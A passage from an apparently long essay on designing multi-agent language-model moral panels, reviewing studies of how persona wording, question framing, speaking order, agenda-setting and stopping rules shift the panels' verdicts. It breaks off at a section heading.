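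Newberry and Ord illustrate the second approach with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a view on which only human welfare matters, 30% in one that also counts vertebrates, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in one that bans pork. Only ten of the 100 delegates in her parliament strongly object to harming clams, but Newberry and Ord expect it to settle on the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to that dish and their version of the parliament rewards bargaining. If each delegate simply cast one vote without bargaining, the curry would get at most 30 votes and lose to the pork pie, which would get 40. Including a theory that values animals may therefore do little for them if the protocol doesn't allow compromise.

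In Ricaud and Galushko's assemblies, no persona represented humans, and the list of rights and duties to be drafted didn't mention them. Humans were allowed to visit the agents' virtual world in 20 of the 40 sessions. Provisions about humans appeared in 9 of those sessions and in 4 of the other 20. Two of the six model families, Gemini and Mistral, wrote 27 of the 33 clauses that mentioned humans. Whether an assembly raised the interests of a group that had no persona therefore depended largely on the base model. Ricaud and Galushko conclude that a convener who wants the result to include human accountability has to write it into the personas, the instructions or the scenario.

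## How much does the wording of personas and questions matter?

To include a Kantian persona on the panel, the designer has to describe Kantian ethics in a paragraph of instructions. If the designer adds that lies are sometimes permissible, the persona's beliefs change, so a different vote would not be surprising. But if the vote changes when the same sentences are merely reformatted as a bulleted list, the change has no moral explanation. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to social simulations in general, distinguishing changes to the simulated situation from changes to the text that describes it. They point out that most studies assume that equivalent texts have equivalent effects.

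Some changes are hard to classify. In the Korean debates, the line reminding agents of their starting position gave them no new information, but it stopped nearly all of them from changing sides.

### Changing what the persona believes

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, measured how far personas change a model's moral answers. They had 15 models each answer a standard 30-item questionnaire about moral values under 100 personas. The models rated each item from 0 to 5, ten times per persona. When the persona stayed the same, the standard deviation of the ratings (a measure of their spread) averaged about 0.01 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.3 for the least consistent models. Across personas, it averaged 0.66 to 1.04, depending on the model.

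Changing the persona mattered at least twice as much as chance, but these models ran at a temperature of 0.1, and chance would matter more at the higher temperatures that panels normally use. Each persona also had only one description, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the personas' beliefs and how much from the wording of their descriptions.

*Synthetic Socratic Debates* shows which traits matter in moral debates. It uses 131 relationship dilemmas from Reddit on which human annotators had split evenly over whether to blame the narrator or the other people involved. The researchers combined six traits (age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality) into 500 personas. Agents rated each case from 1 (the narrator is to blame) to 5 (the others are to blame). Without a persona, GPT-4o averaged 2.86, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.63, Llama 4 Maverick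 2.61 and Qwen3 3.15.

Ideology and personality mattered most. Libertarian-left personas blamed the narrator least and authoritarian-right personas most. Older personas were slightly harsher than younger ones, and social class made no significant difference. Every group of personas made GPT-4o blame the narrator more than it did without a persona, while personas made Llama and Qwen3 blame the narrator less.

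The effect of personality comes partly from loaded wording. The disagreeable persona's description includes the words "distrust, immorality, selfishness", while the agreeable persona's includes "a moral compass". The descriptions also pair low openness with conservative views and little intellect, and high openness with liberal views and a sharp mind. A designer who used these texts to give two ethicists different temperaments would also change their morals.

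The researchers then paired personas that disagreed and let them debate for up to five rounds. Libertarian personas reached agreement more often than authoritarian ones, and usually sooner. Open and agreeable personas also reached agreement often, but they were easier to persuade. When personas low in openness or agreeableness reached agreement, it was more likely to be on their original position. Libertarian-left personas also made more emotional first speeches, averaging 3.22 on a five-point scale for emotional appeal, compared with 2.84 for authoritarian-right personas.

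### One persona in three layouts

In a later experiment, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, kept the persona's content fixed and changed its layout. Their agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The persona was a strategic player who tries to maximise long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit in the opponent's behaviour and stays competitive. The researchers wrote this persona as a short paragraph, a bulleted list and a two-column table, and ran 30 games with each version.

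When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated in 98.2% of their moves with the paragraph layout, about 97% with the table, and 23.0% with the list. DeepSeek V3.2 varied much less, with a largest gap of 7.7 percentage points between two layouts.

The paragraph mentions staying competitive at the end of a sentence, while the list makes it a separate instruction, which might encourage an agent to defect. But the table contains the same four phrases as the list, and GPT-5.2 cooperated almost all the time with the table. The table only adds the labels "Goal", "Observation focus", "Strategy" and "Style". Perhaps GPT-5.2 took "Goal" to mean that long-term payoff was the real aim, and "Style" to mean that competitiveness was only a matter of manner. That would not explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated about 36 points less with either the list or the table than with the paragraph.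 A designer could hardly have predicted these results from the three texts alone.

Moral vocabulary had a smaller effect than layout. When Ye and colleagues described the same game as a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person, GPT-5.2's cooperation rose by 19.3 points. DeepSeek was the only other model to show a statistically reliable change, of about 2 points.

The agents in this experiment played a game rather than debating a moral question. They chose between two moves, exchanged no arguments, and had instructions to pursue their own advantage. The experiment shows that layout alone can change behaviour greatly, but we can't use the 75-point gap to estimate how often a Kantian persona would change its vote.

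A second simulation by Ye and colleagues is a little closer to a panel. It placed 100 agents with fixed views on AI regulation in a social network, where they could post, share and reply. With GPT-5.2, agents took the same type of action in 99.7% of matched decisions whether their persona was written as a list or a paragraph, but they shared or answered the same agent's post in only 55.1%. Some of that difference would arise by chance between any two runs. Writing personas as paragraphs also raised the share of interactions with agents who held other views, by about 5 points with GPT-5.2, but lowered it by about 7 with DeepSeek V4 Flash. On a panel, the layout of a persona could affect whose objections an agent answers, even if the agent's view stays the same.

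### How interaction changes the effect

Because agents respond to each other, a small effect of wording on one agent can become a large effect on the group. To measure this, Ye and colleagues first had each persona play against four simple programs. One always cooperates, one always defects, one chooses at random, and one cooperates first and then copies its opponent's previous move. For each program, they calculated how much cooperation differed between two layouts, ignored whether the difference was positive or negative, and averaged the four results. Ignoring the sign prevents opposite effects from cancelling out. They then subtracted this average from the difference they found when two agents played each other:

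*A* = *S*(agents) − *S*(programs)

Interaction amplifies the effect of the layout if *A* is positive and dampens it if *A* is negative. For GPT-5.2, switching from the paragraph to the list gives an amplification of 75.2 − 27.1 = 48.1 points. The table shows the size of each effect in percentage points.

| Model | List or paragraph, against programs | List or paragraph, between agents | Table or paragraph, against programs | Table or paragraph, between agents |
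|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

For the list, interaction amplified the effect in three models and dampened it in DeepSeek. For the table, it dampened the effect in GPT-5.2 and Claude, amplified it in Gemini, and made no reliable difference in DeepSeek. Interaction therefore doesn't consistently amplify or dampen the effect, even within one model.

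Both outcomes have plausible explanations. If the list makes an agent defect in an early round, its opponent may retaliate, and both may keep defecting until the end. With the table, two agents that begin by cooperating may never encounter the behaviour that would have revealed a difference between the layouts. The measure also depends on the choice of programs. For instance, any strategic persona probably cooperates little with an opponent that always defects, so the layout can make less difference.

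Wording that makes a persona slightly more willing to concede might lead the others in a moral debate to concede, or it might have no effect because the persona's opponents never give it a reason to concede. A designer who tests each persona alone could therefore miss a large effect of wording or worry about one that disappears in debate.

### Rewording the question

Every agent on the panel reads the question, so its wording can move all the votes in the same direction. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had a language model rewrite conflicts from Reddit while keeping the dispute the same. Changing or adding an irrelevant detail, or cutting a sentence, altered 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as chance alone would. Retelling the story from a different point of view altered 24.3%. The effect was largest when the narrator became "the main person" in a third-person account, and the new verdicts more often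 blamed everyone or no one.

A single sentence of self-defence could also backfire. In one case, a man questions his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. The original ends with him asking whether he was wrong, and three of the four models blamed nobody. Those three blamed him when he instead ended by insisting that he did nothing wrong. A hospital that describes its ventilator policy defensively might get a similar reaction from a panel.

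Rearranging the prompt also changed verdicts. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of them, and moving the instructions into the system prompt changed 22.5%. Moving the instructions changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. These figures are not directly comparable with the 7.5% for irrelevant edits, because the researchers tested prompt layout on a smaller sample with a larger share of cases whose verdicts changed easily. That sample had equal numbers of each main verdict, whereas more than half of the verdicts in the full collection blamed the other person, and those were the most stable.

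Some prompts assign the model a role in the conflict. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, GPT-4o's personas averaged 2.72 on the blame scale as outside observers, 3.30 when they imagined being the narrator, and 1.82 when they imagined being the narrator's opponent. A ventilator scenario that begins "You are the doctor on duty" could bias every persona in the same way, regardless of its ethical theory.

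Whether a model reasons before or after deciding affects both its choice and its reasons. In the self-driving car dilemmas, models that reasoned first saved the larger group more often, but Samway and colleagues found that they appealed less to outcomes. Their reasons averaged 0.05 on the scale from −1 (duties and rights only) to +1 (outcomes only), compared with 0.23 for models that decided first. The researchers suspect that a model that decides first relies on associations from its training and then constructs a justification. If so, explanations collected after a panel votes will reveal little about why its members voted as they did.

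Group discussion doesn't seem to remove the effect of framing. In *MAEBE*, Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate 90 moral statements from 1 to 7, alone and in groups of six agents. Some statements were about harming a few people to help many, and others were about making sacrifices for strangers. They then inverted each statement and reversed the rating scale, so that the same moral view should produce the same number. Most models' ratings of the harm statements shifted considerably, sometimes to the other side of neutral, and the groups' ratings shifted as well.

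Not all of this is inconsistency, because some of the inverted statements are not true opposites. One original statement is that people in a survival situation have a duty to share food equally with a stranger, and its inversion is that they have a duty to put their own supply first. Someone who thinks sharing is admirable but optional would reject both. "Disagree" scores 2 on the original scale and 6 on the reversed one, so a consistent view looks like a four-point jump.

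Erisken and colleagues also tried different personas and introductory prompts for their groups and found only small changes in the ratings. This is somewhat reassuring after the Prisoner's Dilemma results. However, they had chosen their main prompt partly because it led most groups to a single answer, and they report that answers generally depend strongly on the system prompt.

### A Kantian persona written twice

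The table gives two versions of a Kantian persona for Zohny's ventilator case. The first two lines follow Kant's own formulas, and the third is a common modern test in the same spirit. Most philosophers would consider the versions equivalent, but each line could favour a different allocation rule.

| Version A | Version B | How the wording could affect the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Every patient has a dignity beyond any price. | Every patient has a worth that nothing can replace. | "Price" may turn the agent against ranking patients. "Nothing can replace" may draw attention to each death and favour saving more lives. |
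| Never treat a patient merely as a means, but always also as an end. | Always treat a patient as an end, and never merely as a means. | A begins with a prohibition, which taking away a ventilator may seem to break. B begins with a duty that also covers patients who are still waiting. |
| Reject any rule that some patient could not reasonably accept. | Adopt only a rule that every patient could reasonably accept. | A invites a search for someone with an objection, such as a patient who would lose a ventilator. B invites a search for terms that people might accept before they fall ill. |

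Version A seems more likely to vote for no withdrawal, and version B for reallocation or the lottery. The second line differs only in the order of two clauses, but this could matter if, as Erisken and colleagues suspect, models respond most strongly to whatever comes first. The third line is logically the same in both versions.

These effects are guesses, but the designer can test them by changing one line at a time. In an invented example, two versions of a persona differ in three lines. Version A votes for no withdrawal in 70 of 100 runs, and version B does so in 40. If replacing only version A's third line with version B's lowers its count to 45, that line can account for most of the difference. The other lines may still matter in combination, and testing every combination would take eight versions of the persona.

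### When are two wordings equivalent?

Researchers usually check rewritten stories by asking people to review them. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, two reviewers examined 100 rewrites. Both judged that every rewrite kept the core conflict, and 94% of the rewrites passed all the checks, which also covered whether the rewrite avoided unintended changes and sounded natural. But two stories can contain the same conflict and give readers different moral information. For example, a narrator who asks "Am I at fault?" expresses a doubt that a neutral report may leave out.

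A stricter test is whether someone could reasonably accept one version and reject the other. The two statements about sharing food fail this test, because someone could think there is a duty to share equally in one case and no duty either way in another. Rejecting the first statement also doesn't commit anyone to the second. For a persona, the designer could give version A to one group of Kant scholars and version B to another, and ask both how the persona should vote in a set of test cases. If the groups agree but the model's votes differ between versions, the difference comes from the model's response to the wording.

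The scholars should decide which paraphrases of a persona to accept before anyone sees the model's votes. If a designer rejects every paraphrase that changes the verdict, the persona will look stable only because of that selection.

Some of the shifts, especially those that follow a change in point of view, can fairly be defended on the grounds that no two wordings mean quite the same thing. Order and emphasis carry information, and a human committee member whose briefing began with "never" might also take it as a hint about what matters most. This defence is much less convincing for GPT-5.2's 74-point gap between a list and a table made of the same phrases.

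If every paraphrase creates a slightly different persona, as the objection holds, then a vote shows only what one wording of the persona led a model to choose, and the designer would need more evidence to call it the Kantian vote. The designer would still have to try several paraphrases to learn whether they lead to the same vote.

One way to judge how much wording matters is to compare how much votes vary among paraphrases of the same moral view with how much they differ between views. Suppose that five paraphrases of the Kantian persona vote for the lottery in 20 to 35% of runs, and five paraphrases of the consequentialist persona in 60 to 75%. Wording matters, but the two views remain distinct. If the ranges were 20 to 70% and 30 to 75%, the designer could make either persona look like the stronger supporter of the lottery by choosing which paraphrases to use.

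## What difference do speaking order and control of the agenda make?

After wording the personas, the designer has to decide the order in which they speak. Equal speakers have no moral claim to go first or last, so a verdict that depends on this choice is hard to defend. The designer also controls the agenda, which is the set of options the agents can vote on and the order of the votes. The agenda does have moral content, because an option that isn't on it can't win, but it can also change the verdict for reasons unrelated to the options' merits.

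### One model, both stubborn and compliant

The best evidence on speaking order in moral debates comes from Sachdeva and van Nuenen. They collected 3,272 everyday conflicts from Reddit and kept the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without personas, had to decide whether to blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or whether the post gave too little information. The models debated in pairs and all three together, and the round-robin debates covered every possible speaking order. The study ran more than 30,000 debates in total, including some with open models. The prompt told the models to prioritize reaching the correct verdict and not to switch just to reach consensus.

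In the synchronous debates, GPT rarely changed its first verdict. It did so in 0.6% of dilemmas (six cases) against Gemini, which changed its own in 41.2%, and in 3.1% against Claude, which changed its own in 28.2%. As a result, the final verdicts largely resembled GPT's first ones. This favored narrators, because GPT had blamed only the other party in 79 to 85% of dilemmas in the first round, compared with 51 to 56% for the other two models.

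Nearly 90% of round-robin debates between GPT and Claude ended after one round when Claude spoke first, because GPT gave the verdict it had just read, compared with only about 40% when GPT spoke first. In the synchronous debates, the two models agreed on 66% of dilemmas when neither could see the other's answer. Reading Claude's verdict therefore seems to have made GPT much more likely to agree, while reading GPT's made Claude less likely to. Gemini went along with whichever model spoke before it in roughly 90% of dilemmas.

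When all three models took part, almost every debate ended in agreement, but speaking order affected which verdict they agreed on. With GPT first and Claude third, the models blamed the other party in more than 70% of dilemmas. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. GPT also changed its verdict more often when it spoke directly after Claude, so the order of the later speakers matters as well as who speaks first.

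### Inertia and conformity in numbers

To measure these tendencies, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model that gives each possible verdict a score:

score = *θ* + *φ* + *α* × *s* + *γ*(previous) × *n*(previous) + *γ*(within) × *n*(within)

- *θ* is the language model's general preference for the verdict, such as GPT's tendency to blame the other party.
- *φ* is how strongly the particular dilemma favors the verdict, which the equation assumes is the same for every language model.
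- *α* is inertia. It applies only if the language model gave this verdict in the previous round (*s* = 1, and otherwise 0).
- *γ*(previous) is conformity to earlier rounds, added once for each time the verdict appeared in them.
- *γ*(within) is conformity within the current round, added once for each agent that has already given the verdict in that round. Synchronous debates have no such agents.

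The probability of a verdict is *e* raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all five verdicts. Adding *γ* to one score therefore multiplies the odds of that verdict by *e*^*γ*. This multiplier is the odds ratio, and a value of 1 means no effect.

| Model | Inertia | Conformity to earlier rounds, per vote | Conformity within the round, per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
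| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.87 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Suppose there are only two options and GPT has a 30% chance of blaming the narrator, which is odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. If one agent has just blamed the narrator, that vote multiplies GPT's odds by 9.20, to 3.94, which is a probability of 3.94/4.94, or about 80%. A second such vote would raise it to 97%. For Claude, one such vote raises the chance from 30% to only 30.6%.

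The table also shows how GPT can usually keep its verdict in one protocol and often change it in the other. Suppose GPT would otherwise be equally likely to choose either of two verdicts, and it gave one of them in the previous round. Inertia alone gives it an 89% chance of repeating that verdict. If another agent has just spoken for the opposite verdict in the current round, the chance falls to about 47% (odds of 8.31/9.20). GPT's inertia is the same in both cases, but it sees votes from the current round only in the round-robin protocol.

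Not every model conforms to earlier votes. DeepSeek had even higher inertia than GPT, but a vote earlier in the round roughly halved the odds that it would give the same verdict. In the two-option example, its chance of blaming the narrator would fall from 30% to about 18%. A designer can't assume that speaking first is an advantage, because with some models it may make disagreement more likely.

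The inertia measured by the equation may partly be consistent judgment. The term *φ* assumes that a dilemma favors the same verdict for every language model. If GPT judged one case differently from the other models and had good reason to keep doing so, its repeated verdict would still count as inertia. More complex equations reduced the estimates but left the differences between the models mostly intact. Results from one of these equations suggest that votes within the round did influence Claude, but mainly when they matched its verdict from the previous round.

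The models' reasons also became more alike when they reached agreement. Another language model identified up to five values in each explanation, such as personal autonomy or empathy. In debates that moved from disagreement to agreement, the overlap between the two models' values rose by 30 to 60%, compared with 6 to 17% in debates that never reached agreement. This overlap doesn't show whether a model adopted its partner's values and then changed its verdict, or changed its verdict first and then gave reasons to match.

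The prompt affected how often the models changed their verdicts, but not which model changed them least. When the instructions gave consensus the same importance as correctness, all three models changed their verdicts more often. GPT's rate rose the most but was still the lowest. When the instructions told the models to prioritize convincing their opponent, the share of Claude–GPT debates that ended without agreement rose from 9.4% to 18.4%.

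Telling an agent that it is in a debate can also change its verdict before it has read the other agents' answers. Answering alone, Gemini blamed both parties in about 25% of dilemmas and only the other party in 27%. In the first round of a synchronous debate, the figures were about 7% and 51%. GPT and Claude changed much less. The solo prompt differed in other ways too, so the mention of a debate may not be the only cause. Still, even the first speaker's verdict may differ from the one the base model would give alone.

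Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate once, at temperature 1. The averages over 1,000 dilemmas are probably reliable, but the verdict on any one dilemma could differ in another run. All three main models are well behind current ones and didn't reason before answering. The odds ratios won't carry over to a panel of newer models, so a designer would have to measure them again.

### First word or last word?

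Experiments on other tasks have found advantages for both early and late speakers. In *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026), teams of one strong model and two copies of a weaker one answered factual multiple-choice questions. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds, and the majority decided. When the strong and weak models had given different answers alone and the team chose one of the two, it chose the strong model's answer in 79.8% of cases if that model spoke first and in 58.8% if it spoke last. Overall accuracy was 68.8% with the strong model first and 66.4% with it last.

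When the strong model spoke last, it followed two copies of the same weaker model, which would often agree with each other. It may have lost influence because it spoke late or because it was outnumbered by then. Having it speak between the two weaker agents would have helped separate these explanations.

A persona's temperament can partly offset the effect of its place in the speaking order. When Xu and colleagues told the strong model to be less agreeable, it regained 9.6 of the 21 percentage points of influence it had lost by speaking last. When they told it to be more agreeable, it lost another 11.1 points. On a moral panel, a gentle care ethicist who speaks last could be at a disadvantage because of both temperament and speaking order, neither of which reflects the merits of care ethics.

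Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, found that agents in later positions had more influence. The agents all answered at the same time, so an agent's position was only the place of its answer in the text that the others read before revising their own. The researchers used the answer key to put the agents with correct answers at the end. With ten agents and one round of debate, this raised accuracy on logic problems from 41.2% to 64.0% for the small model Qwen2.5-3B and from 87.2% to 90.4% for GPT-4o-mini.

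Wrong answers also benefited from being listed late. In a further test on three questions, the researchers listed 40 answers for one side, then added answers for the other. About 20 later answers could reverse the outcome. Sorting the agents by their answers also tended to produce more agreement than a random order, even when the correct answers came first and accuracy was lower. A designer who lists all the utilitarians before all the Kantians might therefore get a stronger consensus than one who mixes them.

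A designer usually doesn't know the right answer, so Zhang and colleagues propose putting the most widely shared answer last. This raised accuracy in many of their tests, mostly by no more than a few points. On a moral question, it would give the best position to the view that already has the most support, which is a questionable way to run a deliberation.

These results don't contradict those of Xu and colleagues. In a round-robin debate, the first speech can influence every speech that follows, because later agents read it before writing their own. In a synchronous debate, the answers are already written, and only the order in which an agent reads them changes. The last answer may have more influence because the agent read it most recently.

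When a judge decides instead of the speakers, having the last word may also help because the opponent cannot reply. In Carro and colleagues' debates, which were mostly on moral questions, the second debater could rebut the first debater's argument from the same round and also gave the final speech. The judge favored the second debater in five of the six pairings of models, all except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

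Some of the second debater's advantage may come from the side it defended. In these sequential debates, the first debater chose a side after reading a description of a judge who would probably disagree with the model's own view. Models often chose the side they thought this judge would prefer, which left their default position to the second debater. The actual judge had no such personality. If it shared the models' defaults, the second debater would have won more often even without the last word. Fixing the sides in advance and changing only who speaks first would test this.

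### Where order had little effect

In some experiments, the effect of speaking order was small or temporary. Bandaru and colleagues tested all six orders of a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, all the agents leaned further right in the first rounds if the Republican opened the debate, and further left if the Democrat did. By the closing statements, after ten rounds, their attitudes were about the same whichever of the two had opened. The arguments may have offset the first speaker's advantage, or the base model's defaults may have drawn the agents towards the same attitudes regardless of order. If the debate had stopped after two rounds, the difference might have remained.

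Hao and colleagues found that shuffling the peers' answers to difficult science questions hardly changed how often agents conformed (29.2% before, 27.2% after). But this test could miss a strong effect of position. If every agent always copied the last answer on the list, shuffling would change which answer it copied but might leave the overall rate of copying almost the same. The comparison by Zhang and colleagues has a similar weakness. They found no significant difference in accuracy between a fixed and a random order, although deliberately sorting the answers made a large difference.

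To find an effect of speaking order, an experimenter has to record when each view's supporter speaks. On a panel allocating ventilators, the experimenter could compare a lottery's share of the votes when its supporter speaks first with its share when its supporter speaks last. Counting only how many agents change sides could miss the effect, because the same number might switch in both cases but toward different views.

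### Who writes the options?

Before anyone speaks, the designer decides what the agents can vote for, as Zohny did with the four ventilator rules. The options can determine the verdict even if no agent changes its mind. The Reddit verdicts illustrate this. In its first solo run, Gemini blamed the narrator in 38.7% of dilemmas, the other party in 26.5%, both in 24.9% and neither in 9.7%, and asked for more information in the rest. Suppose 1,000 agents split in the same proportions over a single dilemma.

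If the agents choose from the full list of verdicts and the most popular one wins, the verdict is that only the narrator is to blame, with 387 votes. If the designer instead asks two yes-or-no questions, whether the narrator is to blame and whether the other party is, the verdict is that both are to blame, which only a quarter of the agents believe. A majority of 636 blame the narrator (the 387 who blame only the narrator plus the 249 who blame both), and a majority of 514 blame the other party (the 265 who blame only the other party plus the same 249).

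Neither way of asking is obviously biased. A hospital could face the same problem if it asked agents separately whether doctors may withdraw ventilators and whether prognosis should decide who gets one. A different majority might support each answer, even if few agents support the combined policy.

Letting the agents write the options takes some of this power away from the designer. But if one view has more seats, its agents can propose more options, and agents on the same base model may all overlook the same alternative. The list also changes with every run, which makes the verdicts harder to compare.

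### The option that comes last

With more than two options, the designer can have the agents vote on them two at a time, as legislatures often do with amendments. *Complexities of Majority Voting* defines an agenda in this sense as a specified order in which the votes take place. The winner of each vote then faces the next option on the agenda.

Suppose a panel of three is choosing among reallocation (A), a weighted lottery (B) and no withdrawal (C). The rankings below are invented.

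| Seat | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | A | B | C |
| Disability-rights advocate | B | C | A |
| Deontologist | C | A | B |

The consequentialist and the deontologist prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. The consequentialist and the advocate prefer B to C, so B beats C. The advocate and the deontologist prefer C to A, so C beats A. Every option loses to another, even though each agent's ranking is consistent. This is Condorcet's paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces to a 1785 essay.

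In such a cycle, the sequence of votes determines the verdict:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

The option introduced last always wins, because it faces the winner of the first vote, which is always the option it can beat. A designer who prefers the lottery only has to hold it back until the second vote. The transcript would show two fair votes, each with a clear majority.

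A designer can also create a cycle by adding an option. If reallocation and the lottery were the only options, reallocation would win. If the designer adds the no-withdrawal rule, the votes can be ordered so that it defeats reallocation first and then loses to the lottery. Adding the rule would therefore change the verdict from reallocation to the lottery, even though the rule itself would not be adopted.

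Agents that think ahead can prevent this result, but the designer keeps control. Suppose the first vote is A against B, and the winner then faces C. The consequentialist, which ranks C last, can foresee that C would beat A but lose to B. It votes for B even though it prefers A, and B becomes the verdict. A designer who knows that the agents will reason this way can choose a different sequence to get the outcome they want. How far agents think ahead may depend on the base model and the prompt, so the same agenda could favor different options on different models.

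Cycles aren't inevitable. If one option beats each of the others, it wins whatever the order of the votes, as long as the agents vote according to their rankings. If three agents ranked three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6%, would produce a cycle. Real rankings aren't random, and agents with the same default values may well agree on one option. But a cycle is more likely when a designer chooses agents for their different priorities than when the agents think alike.

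With four or more options, a designer can also decide which of them face each other early. *Strategic Partitioning and Manipulability in Two-Round Elections* (2026) analyses elections in which an agenda setter divides the candidates into two equal groups and the winners of the groups meet in a final. The agenda setter must choose the groups without knowing how people will vote. The designer of a simulated panel can get better information by running the panel many times and recording the rankings before choosing the sequence for the official debate.

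### What the remedies cost

The simplest way to limit the influence of early speakers is to have all agents answer synchronously. This works less well in later rounds, when each agent reads the others' answers in some order, so the designer should shuffle them separately for each reader. Synchronous agents also can't build on a point someone has just made, and they agree less often. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's synchronous debates between GPT and another model, 9 to 17% of dilemmas ended without agreement, while almost every three-way round-robin reached it. The lower rate of agreement may be acceptable if much of the extra agreement in round-robins comes from conformity. But synchronous debate introduces a different bias by giving the advantage to models with high inertia.

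The ballot should be designed as carefully as the discussion. *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025) describes a setting that either hides earlier votes or shows each agent who has voted for what and why. If earlier votes are visible, voting works like another round-robin, and its order could matter even after a synchronous debate. A secret ballot avoids this and requires nothing extra.

Other formats restrict whose messages each agent can read. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes one in which each agent sees only the previous agent's answer, and another in which all messages go through a moderator. These restrictions limit how far one early speech can spread directly, but they give the previous speaker or the moderator more influence.

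Randomizing the speaking order takes almost no effort and prevents the designer from choosing a favorable order. Over many runs, no persona gets the best position more often than the others. But somebody still speaks first in each run, so if a debate is run only once, its verdict may depend on the order drawn. Randomizing also makes the verdicts vary more between runs, so the designer needs more runs to detect the effect of anything else.

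Averaging over all orders removes the luck of the draw, but the number of orders grows quickly. Three agents have 6 possible orders, four have 24, and six have 720. At 20 runs per order, a panel of six would need 14,400 debates. The designer can get most of the benefit from far fewer. For four agents, these orders are enough:

- A, B, D, C
- B, C, A, D
- C, D, B, A
- D, A, C, B

Each agent occupies each position once and speaks directly after each of the others once. Six orders can achieve the same balance for a panel of six, which reduces the total to 120 debates. This design would detect effects such as GPT's tendency to follow Claude, but it could miss effects that depend on the whole speaking order.

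Averaging over every speaking order removes the advantage of position, but it doesn't give agents equal influence if some conform more than others. Suppose that, answering alone, Claude votes for a lottery 70% of the time and GPT 30%, an average of 50%. They then vote in turn, with the odds ratios from the table. When Claude votes first, GPT's support for the lottery rises to about 57%. When GPT votes first, Claude's stays at about 70%. Averaged over both agents and both orders, support is 57%, because GPT conforms when it votes second and Claude doesn't.

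Averaging across speaking orders to correct for their effect can also hide how large that effect is. If the lottery wins 90% of runs when its supporter speaks first and 30% when its supporter speaks last, an average of 60% looks like moderate support. The two separate figures are more informative. Collecting private verdicts before the debate would also show how far each order moved the panel, and would require one extra answer per agent.

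The best protection against agenda effects is to have every agent rank all the options on a single ballot. The software can then work out the result of every pairwise vote without choosing a sequence. Ranking four options takes little extra work, but an agent may rank the ones it cares least about arbitrarily, and checking for this would require repeated ballots. If one option beats all the others, the sequence wouldn't have changed the outcome, provided the agents voted by their rankings. If the pairwise results form a cycle, the panel has no majority choice, and the designer should report the cycle instead of choosing a sequence that hides it.

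## How do stopping rules and voting rules settle the verdict?

When every agent ranks all the options on one ballot, the sequence of votes matters only if there is a cycle. The designer must still decide when the agents vote and how the software counts their ballots. Either decision can change the verdict even if the agents and their arguments stay the same.

### When the debate ends

Most designers fix the number of rounds in advance. This gives every agent the same number of turns and keeps designers from stopping the debate when the result suits them. But agents may settle an easy question in the first round and still be changing sides on a hard one when the debate ends.

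The alternative is to stop once enough agents agree. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared three thresholds on panels of three personas: a majority (more than 50%), a supermajority (more than 66%) and unanimity. The agents spoke in turn, and each stated whether it agreed with the message before its own. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, about 80% of discussions ended in the first round under either the majority or the supermajority rule, compared with about 60% under unanimity. The first two rules performed alike because two agents out of three satisfy both. On a panel of six, four votes (66.7%) also satisfy both. Zohny's ventilator lottery, which won by four votes to two, would therefore pass a threshold of "more than 66%" but fail one of "more than two thirds".

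Such quick agreement may be weak evidence that the answer is good. Kaesberg and colleagues noticed that agents often improved on the first agent's answer instead of proposing their own. With a low threshold, the debate can end before any agent proposes an alternative.

It may also matter whether the agents know that a round is the last. In their political debates, Bandaru and colleagues compared runs that ended with an announced closing statement with runs that ended on an ordinary turn. They measured each agent's final movement with a ratio:

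*R* = (middle − final) / (middle − opening)

Here "middle" is the agent's average attitude over the middle rounds. *R* is 1 if the agent returns to its opening attitude, 0 if it stays at its middle one, and negative if it moves further from where it began. For Republican personas, *R* averaged −2.18 with the announcement and −0.03 without it, and the announcement usually moved them towards the Democrats. The other personas changed much less. But *R* exaggerates small movements. If a Republican had moved only 0.2 points by the middle rounds, −2.18 would mean a further 0.44 points on a seven-point scale. The closing prompt also asked agents to reflect any shifts in their opinions, which may have encouraged them to report some.

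### When the agents never agree

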